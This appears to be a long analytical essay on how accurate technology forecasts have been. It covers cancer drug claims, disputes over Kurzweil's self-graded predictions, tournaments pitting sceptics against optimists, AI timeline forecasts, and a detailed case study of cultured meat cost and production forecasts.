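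In *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?*, Waters and Prasad (2021) did a similar count for cancer. They searched for articles from 1999 to 2009 that described experimental treatments with words like "breakthrough" or "highly promising", and found 88 articles making 70 distinct claims. By 2020, doctors had adopted treatments based on 12 of the 70 claims, or 17% (roughly 10% to 28% allowing for sampling error).

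That is over three times the earlier rate, but many of these promises were made when the treatment was much closer to clinical use. Waters and Prasad included early human trials and review articles. In their table, five of the 17 articles whose treatments succeeded appeared less than a year before approval, and one of those, on the drug imatinib, appeared at almost the same time. Without those five, the rate per article falls from 19% to 14%.

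The study also matched articles to drugs quite generously. An article on immunotherapy for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, was credited with bevacizumab, which works mainly by cutting off a tumour's blood supply. A stricter test gives a much lower figure. Only eight of the 88 articles, or 9%, led to a treatment shown to help patients live longer, and the median gain was 2.8 months.

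Most drugs that enter human trials also fail. The trade association BIO and its partners followed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found that 52% passed the first phase of trials, 29% of those passed the second and 58% of those passed the third. Regulators then approved 91% of the drugs that companies submitted. Multiplying these rates gives an approval rate of about 8% for drugs that enter human trials. For cancer drugs, the rate was about 5%.

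Cancer claims can succeed more often (17%) than cancer drugs (5%) because several companies can test drugs based on one idea, and the idea succeeds if any of them works. If ten drugs each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 40% (1 − 0.95^10). The rate for products is therefore the right one for judging a single company's product, even if the idea behind it has good prospects.

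Medical forecasts have also scored very highly. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, describe experts who in 2001 estimated the chances of various breakthroughs in Alzheimer's disease and heart disease over the next 20 years. In 2017 other experts judged 15 of 17 forecasts, or 88%, to be close to correct or "directionally correct". Including "directionally correct" forecasts makes the test much easier to pass. The 2001 experts had estimated likelihoods, so a forecast that a breakthrough was unlikely could also be correct. Three breakthroughs happened that nobody on the panel had predicted.

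### One futurist, several scores

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains forecasts for 2009, 2019 and later years. He and others have graded them very differently.

| Grader | Forecasts | What counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 147, for 2009 | Correct or "essentially correct" | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements, for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
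| The same volunteers | The same statements | True | 27% |
| 34 other volunteers | 105 statements, for 2019 | True or weakly true | About 24% |
| A software engineer | A list on Wikipedia | True as written | 7% |

The last row covers a different selection of forecasts, so grading alone can't account for the gap between 7% and 86%. But the first three rows all cover forecasts for 2009 from the same book, and they still range from 27% to 86%.

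Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, marked 115 of the 147 predictions as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Those 12 had not come true by the end of 2009, but he expected them to within a few years and thought that was close enough because the book made its forecasts by decade. The nine volunteers also allowed extra time, until 2011, so lateness alone can't explain why their ratings were so much harsher.

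They seem to have disagreed mostly about what the forecasts meant. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked that true by counting cameras and music players as computers. Each reading is possible, but he resolved nearly every doubt in his own favour.

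But he had a fair complaint about his critics. One of them had listed three correct forecasts and five false ones, and left out almost all the others. Critics had also dismissed the idea of telephones that translate speech, but apps that did this came out before the end of 2009.

Kurzweil also had a financial reason to want a good score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* observes that his enterprises depended on the credibility of his vision. One of them, Singularity University, charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course. Other futurists who graded themselves also did well. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* rates 66% of the forecasts by its author's group as correct and another 22% as essentially correct. It also reports that a former president of the World Future Society had scored 67%.

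Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one forecast. A volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil the results* gave the example of a passage about "intelligent roads". Kurzweil predicted they would be in use for long-distance travel, but local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true. The passage scores 50% if the statements are counted separately and 0% if they are counted as one forecast.

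Grading a forecast as a whole rather than part by part can change the total a lot. If 42% of single statements are true, and each forecast contains three independent statements, then only 7% of forecasts will be entirely true (0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42). The match with the engineer's 7% is a coincidence. Real statements in the same passage tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the drop smaller, but a grader who requires every part to be right will still give a lower score than one who counts the parts.

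Splitting a forecast into separate statements can also make a forecaster look less accurate. If four statements depend on the same invention and it doesn't arrive, one mistake is counted as four.

Some correct predictions were also easy to make. The same volunteer thought it almost trivial that China would be "a powerful economic player" by 2009. Another commenter disagreed, because Japan's growth had once looked just as inevitable. Now that everyone knows what happened to China, it is hard to judge how obvious the prediction was in 1999 without a poll from that year.

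More recent lists have the same problems. Cuth (2026), in *Eighty-two named predictions. Most of them aged badly*, collected confident technology predictions from 1940 to 2026 and found that most had not come true by their predicted dates. But Cuth chose them by hand, so their failure rate is no better a guide to optimists in general than *The Experts Speak* is to sceptics. In the introduction, Cuth also credits the computer scientist Donald Knuth with correctly predicting that he would still use a fountain pen in fifty years. Knuth made that prediction in 1996, so it can't be confirmed until 2046.

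### Why computing looks more predictable

Forecasts about computing and information did unusually well in Albright's study and in Kott and Perconti's, and Fye and colleagues noticed the same for computers and robots. Albright suggested that people in 1967 could already see computers steadily becoming cheaper and more powerful, and only had to assume that the trend would continue. Housing and transport had no trend as reliable.

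But most of Kurzweil's forecasts were about computing too, and he relied on the same trends. The 34 volunteers who graded his 105 statements for 2019 were unanimous on only five. They marked all five false, and all five were about lifelike virtual contact, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images or a "fully convincing" sense of touch. A forecaster can use the trend in chip prices to predict how much computing a dollar will buy in 20 years, but not whether engineers will learn to imitate touch or whether people will want to meet that way. Wise had found the same weakness in much older predictions, which were less accurate about the effects of technology than about the technology itself.

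### What happens to late arrivals

Many of these differences depend on whether a forecast that comes true late counts as a success. Suppose someone in 1980 forecast that ten inventions would arrive by 2000. Eight arrived, in 1990, 1995, 1998, 2002, 2005, 2008, 2015 and 2025, and two never did.

| What counts as a hit | Hits out of ten |
|---|---|
| Arrived in exactly 2000 | 0 |
| Arrived by 2000 | 3 |
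| Arrived between 1994 and 2006 (within 30% of the horizon) | 4 |
| Arrived by 2026 | 8 |

The same forecaster scores anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on the scoring rule. A real example is the US government's target of solar modules at 50 cents a watt by 1986. The price reached that level around 2010, so the target was a clear miss under every rule except the last.

The best rule depends on what people want to know. An investor whose money will run out in 2000 should care about the three inventions that had arrived by then. Someone who wants to know whether engineers can ever build such things would look at the eight. But counting the eight is unfair to sceptics in the same way as grading predictions of "never", because the optimist's score can only go up as time passes.

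## Were sceptics wrong more often than optimists?

Nobody can say whether sceptics were wrong more often than optimists overall, because hardly anyone has recorded what both groups forecast about the same technologies. The share of optimistic forecasts that came true doesn't show how often sceptics were wrong, because sceptics did not dispute every optimistic forecast. They chose which technologies to doubt, and they may have chosen well or badly.

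A fair test would ask both sides for probabilities on the same dated questions before anyone knew the answers. Suppose an optimist gives each of ten technologies a 70% chance of arriving by a set date, and a sceptic gives each a 20% chance. If four arrive, the optimist's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.33 and the sceptic's is slightly better at 0.28. A forecast of 40% for each technology would have scored 0.24, better than both. The optimist and the sceptic would tie if 45% arrived, which is halfway between their forecasts.

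### Both sides on the same questions

Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) write in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight* that it is usually very difficult to compare a technology foresight exercise with what happened later. They made this comparison for medical devices after five years and found that the experts had made mistakes in both directions.

The record of Britain's early-warning service for new health technologies is easier to score, because it predicted both which technologies would have a significant impact and which would not. Three to five years later, experts judged that 98% of the technologies the service had dismissed had little impact, and that only 14% of those it had picked had a significant one.

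This is weaker support for the sceptics than it seems, because the figures imply that only about 6% of all the technologies had much impact. Someone who dismissed everything would have been right about 94% of the time. The service's picks were more than twice as likely as the average technology to have much impact, which is useful for deciding what to watch. The service may also have made some of its own predictions wrong, since part of its job was to help control how quickly hospitals adopted new technologies.

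The best paired evidence comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its 169 participants included experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters", who have excellent records at forecasting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Some of the technology results follow.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Outcome |
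|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 320,000 tonnes | 600,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did, in July 2025 |
| Average probability given to the actual results of four AI tests, including the Olympiad | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

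The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in every row. This made them less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, but more accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, but did no better than extending the trend. On these questions, combining the sceptics' and optimists' forecasts therefore worked better than siding with either group.

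### Which way do experts lean?

In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, studied a 1993 German survey and a 1998 Austrian one. The more highly people rated their own knowledge of a topic, the more optimistic they were about it. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. Tichy thinks specialists are too involved in their subject and underestimate how hard it is to turn an idea into a product and get people to use it.

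Tichy wrote only four years after the Austrian survey, too soon to check most long-range forecasts. His comparison therefore shows that specialists were more hopeful than other experts, but not that they were wrong.

*Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) found that participants in six Delphi studies gave higher probabilities to events they wanted and lower ones to events they feared. The effect shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear. Some of it could be justified, because people work to bring about what they want.

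Experts have tended to be too pessimistic about how fast the cost of energy technologies would fall. Meng and colleagues found this for five of the six technologies they checked, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts in 2020 expected future wind power to cost half what a similar survey had predicted in 2015. One reason may be fear of embarrassment. Gambhir, a researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that fast.

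These findings can all be true if specialists underestimate both the obstacles facing a new product and how fast an established one gets cheaper. Solar panels and wind turbines were already selling in large numbers, whereas many Delphi questions are about when something will first come into use. Hydrogen also fits the pattern, since very little of it was made with renewable electricity in 2022.

### The case against the sceptics

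*Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a much stronger claim, that "elite common sense" almost always massively underestimates what will become feasible. Its author formed this impression after tracking down many old predictions and reading histories of invention. The author thought futurists were far more accurate about feasibility, but often too optimistic about dates and poor at predicting social effects and which inventions would sell.

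If this is right, sceptics who say "it can't be done" are usually wrong, while those who say "not by then" or "nobody will buy it" have a much better record. This is plausible, and it would explain why people who argue about the sceptics' record are so often arguing about different kinds of claim.

But the author admits that it is only an impression and that a systematic survey would be better. The comparison also favours futurists, because it has no deadline and excludes their ideas that grossly violate known physics, which sceptics were most clearly right to reject.

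For technologies that remain undecided, the author looks at which way informed opinion has been moving. The author counts artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) in the futurists' favour because more intellectuals believed in it by 1980 than in 1955. This is an odd test for an argument that informed opinion is usually wrong about technology.

Readers disagreed in the comments. One recommended Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*, saying it found that most predictions were wrong and that too much optimism was more common than too little. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, also concluded that futurists' overall record is quite bad. Luu and the LessWrong author could both be right if Luu judged predictions by their dates and details, and the LessWrong author judged only whether the technology could be built.

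### Doubts that held up

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that a jar of heavy water with a palladium electrode was producing far more heat than any chemical reaction could. They suggested that deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen in the water, was fusing at room temperature. According to Scientific American, fusion in conventional physics ignites at millions of degrees.

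Physicists also had a more specific reason for doubt. When two deuterium nuclei fuse in the usual way, about half the reactions release a neutron. Producing one watt of heat would require about 1.7 trillion reactions a second, which would release nearly a trillion neutrons a second and endanger anyone standing near the jar. Believers replied that the reaction might produce helium and heat instead, so laboratories looked for helium too. One laboratory that reported to the US government's Energy Research Advisory Board (1989) found no helium and no charged particles. It detected some neutron signals but attributed them to false positives.

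According to Greco's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021), the board's panel spent six months on the question, visited six laboratories and studied at least 114 papers and other communications. It found no convincing evidence of a new nuclear process. In its draft that July, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*, the panel advised against special research centres "at the present time" but did not object to ordinary grants. Cold fusion's defenders say that vested interests then kept the field short of money. According to a book review in Asia Times, however, public and private backers in several countries have since spent tens of millions of dollars each, and none has reliably reproduced the effect.

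The nuclear-powered aeroplane had far more official support. In August 1945 *Newsweek* printed a picture of an atomic flying wing, reproduced in *Convair Nuclear Propulsion Jet*, with a dot to show how little fuel it would need. The dot was fair for the fuel alone, but it left out the reactor and the heavy shielding needed to protect the crew from radiation. When President Kennedy cancelled the project in March 1961, it had taken 15 years and $1 billion. Kennedy thought the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote", and that even a first experimental flight would cost another billion, according to Time's *Grounded by the Budget*. The L.A. Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011) records that General Electric, which was working on the engines, publicly disputed both points.

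No crew has ever flown a nuclear-powered aircraft, so Kennedy was right to be sceptical. But he also ended the American funding for one, and a sceptic who can do that is hard to prove wrong. The Soviet Union also failed to build one, which is better evidence for his view because he had no control over that.

Conventional fusion power is a case in which a sceptic doubted the timing. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. At a conference in Geneva in 1958, Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb, thought that controlled fusion was possible, but that the machinery would be so complicated and radioactive that the power might be too expensive before the end of the century. By 1989, physicists had spent 30 years and perhaps $10 billion on fusion and had produced nothing "in the way of useful energy" (Physics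 Today, 1989). No fusion plant sold electricity in the twentieth century.

These cases are hand-picked too, but they let us compare the doubters' reasons with those of the sceptics who were wrong.

### Wrong for good reasons

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, asked readers for cases where scientists had wrongly called something impossible or extremely difficult, even though the evidence at the time favoured their view. He could think of only two.

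Enrico Fermi estimated that a nuclear chain reaction had only a ten per cent chance of being possible. He called this a "remote possibility", but the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* quotes the exchange. Yudkowsky had thought Fermi's figure too low, but changed his mind after learning that every route to a bomb may have depended on uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Even the reactors that made plutonium ran on it. If the Earth had contained much less uranium-235, Fermi's pessimism would have been correct.

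The other was Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Sun was only tens of millions of years old, when it is about 4.6 billion. It shows how an argument from a conservation law can fail, although it was not a doubt about technology. Energy cannot come from nothing, so Kelvin worked out how long the Sun could have shone on the energy sources he knew of, chiefly its contraction under gravity. The law was right, but his list of sources was incomplete because nobody had discovered nuclear energy. Kelvin had allowed for this in 1862 by making an exception for sources "now unknown to us".

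Doubts about perpetual motion have lasted because no machine, whatever it contains, can put out more energy than goes in. A. W. Bickerton's argument against Moon rockets failed because it also assumed that the fuel had to escape Earth along with the payload.

Readers suggested other cases. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that a crystal one atom thick would be unstable, but in 2004 two of them isolated graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon. According to one reader, the theory was correct for a free-standing sheet, but the sceptics had forgotten that people could lay it on a backing. Another reader cited the philosopher Auguste Comte, who said in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. Within a few decades, astronomers were working this out from the colours in starlight.

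One reader argued that it was unfair to infer from the shortage of good examples that mistaken sceptics had usually missed something they could have known. Most supposed breakthroughs fail, often because of obstacles that nobody foresaw, so a scientist without strong evidence of success is right to expect failure. The reader advised anyone who doubted this to read old journals and "note the zillions of amazing breakthroughs that did not pan out". This is a good defence of sceptics who said that a technology would probably fail, but not of those who said that it would never work.

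### More than one way to succeed

Gwern, in *Technology Forecasting*, blames many mistaken doubts on a failure to consider alternatives. A critic finds a step that won't work and declares the goal impossible, although engineers are free to use another method or avoid the step. For example, proving that the Wrights' machine could never flap like a bird would not have shown that it could not fly.

If a project needs five steps and has one method for each, with an 80% chance of working, the chance that all five succeed is 33% (0.8^5). With two such independent methods for each step, each step's chance of success rises to 96%, and the chance of completing all five rises to 82%.

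Independence matters here because a second method for a step adds little if it tends to fail for the same reason as the first. For example, the many routes to a nuclear bomb that all ran through uranium-235 were hardly separate. Gwern accepts this, and also accepts doubts based on physical law. He expects scientists to write whole human genomes from scratch before they can breed embryos over many generations in the laboratory, because there are several ways to assemble DNA but probably only one good way to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm.

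Apreda and colleagues similarly traced their medical-device experts' mistakes to a failure to think in terms of functions. An expert thinking about better needles may miss a device that delivers the drug without one.

But Gwern's main historical examples, the Manhattan Project, the Moon landing and Edison's light bulb, all succeeded. Fusion researchers also tried several routes at once, including magnets, lasers and heavy-ion beams, and none had produced useful power by 1989.

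The argument also supports optimism about goals much better than optimism about particular technologies. Gwern points out that when vacuum tubes could shrink no further, computers kept improving because transistors took over. A sceptic who said tubes would soon reach their limit was right, and would have been wrong only to conclude that computers would stop improving. The American military likewise got its long-range weapons without nuclear aeroplanes, by using missiles and bombers that refuelled in the air. The more ways there are to reach a goal, the easier it is to do without any one of them. An investor in a single company should therefore take doubts about its design seriously, even if someone else is very likely to solve the problem.

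### Cost and demand

Doubts about cost are the most likely to go out of date, as they did for solar cells. One clue is whether the product is modular, meaning that factories can make many small, identical units. The models that Meng and colleagues used forecast lower costs for 2030 than experts did for the more modular energy technologies, and higher costs for the less modular ones. A sceptic who says a technology is too expensive therefore has a weaker case against solar panels than against power stations.

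Low prices don't help if few people want the product. J. Storrs Hall argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that regulation and a fear of using energy held flying cars back. The Asia Times reviewer thinks people just don't want them very much. The reviewer estimates that a flying car would clearly beat both cars and airliners only on trips of about 150 to 500 miles, which few people make often enough to justify owning one. Hall replies that restaurants and resorts would spring up at the right distances. The reviewer answers that nobody would build them until many people had flying cars, which people wouldn't buy until those places existed.

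This doubt is more convincing than that of the *Manchester Guardian* writer who in 1908 could see no practical use for aeroplanes, because it is based on actual journeys and the alternatives to them. It is still less secure than a doubt based on physics, since buyers sometimes find uses nobody had thought of.

Hall is hard to class as either a sceptic or an optimist. In the 2021 edition of his book he is optimistic about cold fusion, but he writes that wind and solar power cannot supply the energy civilisation needs at an affordable price. China is willing to build nuclear reactors, but it has been adding solar power far faster than nuclear power.

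### Artificial intelligence

The early optimists about AI predicted advances much too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do.

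Some sceptics of the time also did poorly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked chess programs in 1965 and lost a game to one two years later. In 1960 Mortimer Taube, an expert on indexing documents, denied that machines could play chess. But as a reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out, Taube meant that a machine could not experience the board as a person does, a claim that winning games doesn't refute.

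From about 2016, forecasts more often predicted progress too late. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026, but chatbots could do it by 2023. The researchers' middle estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was about 2060 in the team's 2022 survey and 2047 a year later.

The people closest to the work had expected faster progress. An older analysis by AI Impacts found that researchers working on general intelligence gave dates roughly two decades earlier than other AI researchers, who in turn gave earlier dates than outsiders. AI Impacts suspected that most of the bias was in the smaller, more optimistic groups, because optimists are more likely to enter such a field. That was a sensible guess, but progress since then has been closer to those groups' forecasts.

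The 2022 tournament took place during this change. Its superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. AI systems reached gold, and by late 2026 they had also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Several models now forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

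The tournament's results still exaggerate the sceptics' errors a little, because only a success could settle the Olympiad question by 2025. The four AI results also reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are not independent errors.

A tally of AI forecasts would depend heavily on the dates it covered. One that stopped in 2010 would favour those who said the predicted advances would not arrive by then, while one that began in 2016 would favour the optimists. One unresolved question from a 2022 forecasting tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

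## What does the record add to the dispute over cultured meat?

Companies grow cultured meat from animal cells in tanks instead of raising and slaughtering animals for it. It is still unclear whether it will ever be a common food, and both sides appeal to history. Supporters cite the experts who underestimated solar power, while critics cite the many promises that cultured meat was a few years away.

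### Solar power as a model

Elliot Swartz, the Good Food Institute's lead scientist for cultured meat, wrote in a 2021 essay published by the institute that optimists tend to act, while pessimists have "a humbling track record of failing to envision novel technological paradigms".

He had once been a sceptic. As a doctoral student in 2016, he was spending over $1,000 a month on nutrients and chemicals for growing cells, and he thought meat made this way would be far too expensive. He changed his mind because biologists already knew how to turn stem cells into muscle and fat, so cultured meat seemed to need only larger scale and lower costs. People looking for an Alzheimer's drug, by contrast, did not know what caused the disease.

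Swartz took solar power as his model. He hoped that buyers of premium meat would give cultured meat a first market while it was still expensive, as satellites had done for solar cells. He also wrote that the fall in solar prices "shattered every forecast", although the US government's early price target had been too optimistic.

Most of the essay is more careful than the line about pessimists. Swartz admitted that the only approved product was selling at a loss in two restaurants in one country. He also said there was too little data to estimate an experience curve, and that solar power had needed massive public and private investment. His real reasons for optimism concern cells and costs, and they don't depend on experts having been wrong about anything else.

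### What would a kilogram cost?

Humbird (2021), in *Scale-up economics for cultured meat*, estimated what large factories would have to spend. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the work from Humbird, a process engineer, who reasoned like this:

1. Animal cells grow much more slowly than microbes. He assumed that their mass doubles once a day.
2. Growing cells release ammonia, lactate and carbon dioxide, which slow their growth. Ordinary cells in a 20,000-litre tank would have to stop at 7 grams per litre, so he assumed improved cells that could reach 110.
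3. Much bigger tanks do not help, because carbon dioxide is harder to remove from them. Bubbling more gas through the tank can kill the cells, which have no rigid wall.
4. Microbes can overrun a batch, so the factory needs sterile equipment and clean rooms. A plant making 6,800 tonnes a year would cost $328 million.
5. The cells need pure amino acids, the building blocks of protein. They also need growth factors, which are proteins that regulate growth.

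| | Cost per kilogram of cells |
|---|---|
| Sugar and amino acids | $19 |
| Growth factors | $3 |
| Equipment and buildings | $12 |
| Labour, power and supplies | $3 |
| Total | $37 |

A different design, which continuously filters out the waste, would cost $51. Humbird thought the cost had to be below about $25 for cultured meat to become an affordable occasional food, because shops would charge at least twice that. Replacing the pure amino acids with a cheap soya extract would cut the $37 to $22, but no suitable extract existed. He concluded that cultured meat needed both better cells and cheap nutrients, and that even these might not be enough.

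Humbird estimated the cost of cultured meat and did not claim that it is impossible. His analysis resembles the physicists' step-by-step estimate of the cost of solar modules in the 1970s, which held up for decades and then proved far too high. A careful estimate can also be too low, as forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were.

In GFI's *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis*, Swartz and two colleagues replied that drug manufacture was a poor guide to making meat. Humbird had taken much of his data from the hamster cells that drug companies use. Those companies want the protein the cells secrete and treat the cells as waste, so for 60 years they have been improving the cells for a purpose almost opposite to making meat. Swartz and his colleagues also said that food-grade amino acids might work as well as pharmaceutical ones, and that tanks would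 get cheaper if manufacturers made thousands of them.

GFI added that Humbird's assumed market of 100,000 tonnes a year was only about 2% of the world's premium meat and seafood, so companies could sell all 100,000 tonnes at high prices. That would help the companies survive, but Humbird asked whether cultured meat could replace a noticeable share of ordinary meat.

Another study, which GFI commissioned from the consultancy CE Delft, put the cost at about $149 a kilogram. *Entomoculture*, a later cost assessment, reports that this fell to $5.66 under optimistic assumptions. The lower figure is what meat would cost if several improvements all worked, and doesn't measure how likely they are to work. *Environmental Impacts of Cultured Meat* reports that the cost studies identify the same obstacles, including the need for better cells, much larger sterile tanks and cheap amino acids. The two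 sides largely agree on which improvements are needed, but disagree about whether they will be achieved.

### Ten hits and eighty misses

The researcher Neil Dullaghan collected 273 public predictions about cultured meat, most of them from companies that make it. By January 2022, 90 of the predictions about when it would be on the market could be checked. Ten (11%) had come true, and the other 80 had all been too optimistic. Nobody on the list had correctly predicted a sale more than seven years ahead.

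Even 11% overstates the forecasters' accuracy. Dullaghan read the predictions literally, so three of the hits are statements that a product was "at least" some number of years away. Another is a company's announcement that it would start selling that same week. Without those four, the hit rate is six out of 86, or 7%.

However, some of the 80 misses are repeated predictions about the same product. In February 2018 Josh Tetrick, the head of Eat Just, said it would introduce a cultured meat at the end of that year. In 2019 the company promised a chicken nugget in Asia within the year, and it sold one in Singapore in December 2020. The list counts this as two misses and a hit, although it was one product that arrived two years late.

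Dullaghan warned that the list was not a systematic sample. Companies that need investors have a reason to promise early dates, and pessimists may never have given a date. The count is therefore good evidence about how far to trust a company's launch date, but poor evidence about what scientists in general expected. It also cannot show whether cultured meat will eventually succeed.

### What has happened since

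When Dullaghan first published the list in 2021, 113 predictions about cultured meat reaching the market were still open, and most were due by 2026. Many named a particular company or kind of meat, so scoring them properly would mean checking each one.

Some cultured meat products have reached the market. AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive* lists Singapore, Israel, Australia and New Zealand among the places with several approved products. GFI (2026) reports the first sale in an American shop and the first servings in Australian restaurants.

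Promises of cheap meat in large quantities have done worse. In 2018 Memphis Meats, now called Upside Foods, was aiming to match the supermarket price of $3 to $4 a pound by 2021. By mid-2026 it had paused its plans for a large factory in Illinois.

GOOD Meat, Eat Just's cultured-meat business, broke ground in Singapore in June 2022 on what Tetrick said would be Asia's largest cultured-meat plant. The plant was supposed to open in early 2023 and make tens of thousands of pounds of meat a year. Watson (2026), in *GOOD Meat's Singapore cultivated meat assets seized, set for auction*, reports that the $46 million plant never opened, and that a court officer will auction its unused tanks on 15 December 2026. Even if each plant made 90,000 pounds a year, it would take about 2,400 of them to produce 100,000 tonnes a year.

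In 2022 Tetrick was also planning 250,000-litre tanks, more than ten times the size of those in Humbird's main example. He said he was not certain they would work, but saw "a high probability of success". By 2025 he had concluded that plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars were not commercially viable. He now wanted a plant that would cost around $100 million and make tens of millions of pounds of meat a year. Humbird's $328 million plant would make about 15 million pounds, so Tetrick's view of such plants was now close to Humbird's.

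Investment in cultured meat has fallen sharply since 2021. AgFunderNews counts $989 million that year and $82.6 million in 2025. Its 2025 figure is slightly higher than its 2024 figure, whereas GFI's *State of the Industry* shows a fall from $144 million to $73.9 million between those years. Both 2025 figures are less than a tenth of AgFunder's figure for 2021.

The closures fit Humbird's analysis but do not prove it, because cost is not the only explanation. The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026) also blames slow regulation and doubtful consumers, and the World Food Policy Center counts seven US states that have banned cultured products in some way. These causes affect one another, since investors are less willing to pay for a factory if they doubt that its product will be cheap or legal.

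### The forecasts for 2051

Dullaghan and his colleague Linch Zhang paid six people to estimate future production for Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* (2022). Five had excellent records on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the sixth was a cultured-meat scientist. The table shows their combined probabilities that companies would sell more than a given amount of cultured meat in some 12-month period before the end of each year listed.

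| Tonnes | 2031 | 2036 | 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15% | 22% | 46% |
| 1 million | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| 10 million | Not asked | 3% | 18% |
| 50 million | Not asked | Not asked | 9% |

The world produces about 545 million tonnes of conventional meat and seafood a year. The forecasts covered only products whose meat was more than 51% cultured cells, and they assumed that no transformative AI would arrive first.

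The required growth helps to explain the low numbers. If companies made ten tonnes in 2021, which is probably an overestimate, output would have to grow by an average of about 150% a year to reach 100,000 tonnes by 2031. World solar installations grew by about 29% a year between 2010 and 2024. Very small industries can grow faster than large ones, but growing by 150% a year for ten years would be extraordinary.

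In September 2025 The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, released two evaluations of the forecasts. Manheim (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050"*, judged the work "methodologically sound but limited and misleading". He thought it should have considered luxury products, which could pay for early factories as sports cars had for Tesla. He also complained that the six forecasters never discussed their answers, and that the averages hid how much they disagreed. Two of them put the chance of 50 million tonnes by 2051 above 40%, although the combined figure was 9%.

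Rethink Priorities averaged the forecasts by converting each probability to odds and taking the geometric mean, which gives very low probabilities a strong influence. Suppose two of six forecasters say 40% and the other four say 3.7%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, while an ordinary average gives 16%. Neither average shows that the forecasters were split into two groups.

Manheim, like the panel, expected production to stay below 100,000 tonnes until 2031, but he thought the panel's 46% for 2051 was far too low. He also believed that the forecasts had reduced charitable funding. If so, they may have been partly self-fulfilling.

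The other evaluator, the biologist Estere Seinkmane, argued that the forecasts relied on outdated evidence. The panel had given only a 52% chance that more than 250 researchers would be working on cultured meat by 2036, and Seinkmane thought the field had passed that number by 2025. Companies were also claiming costs below $20 a kilogram.

Companies' cost claims deserve caution. In 2021 Future Meat claimed a cost of $17, but Rethink Priorities noted that it might be closer to $30 once buildings, equipment and labour were included. Future Meat later renamed itself Believer Meats, and Manheim listed it among the companies whose new factories would soon provide better evidence. Harvey (2026), in *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*, reports that the company had just finished its factory when it closed in December 2025, three months after the evaluations,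 because it could not raise more money.

Supporters still cite similar figures. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, reports that Mosa Meat has cut its costs by a factor of 100,000 since 2013, to about €8 a pound by his calculation (roughly €18 a kilogram). That would meet Humbird's target if it covered every cost of a working factory.

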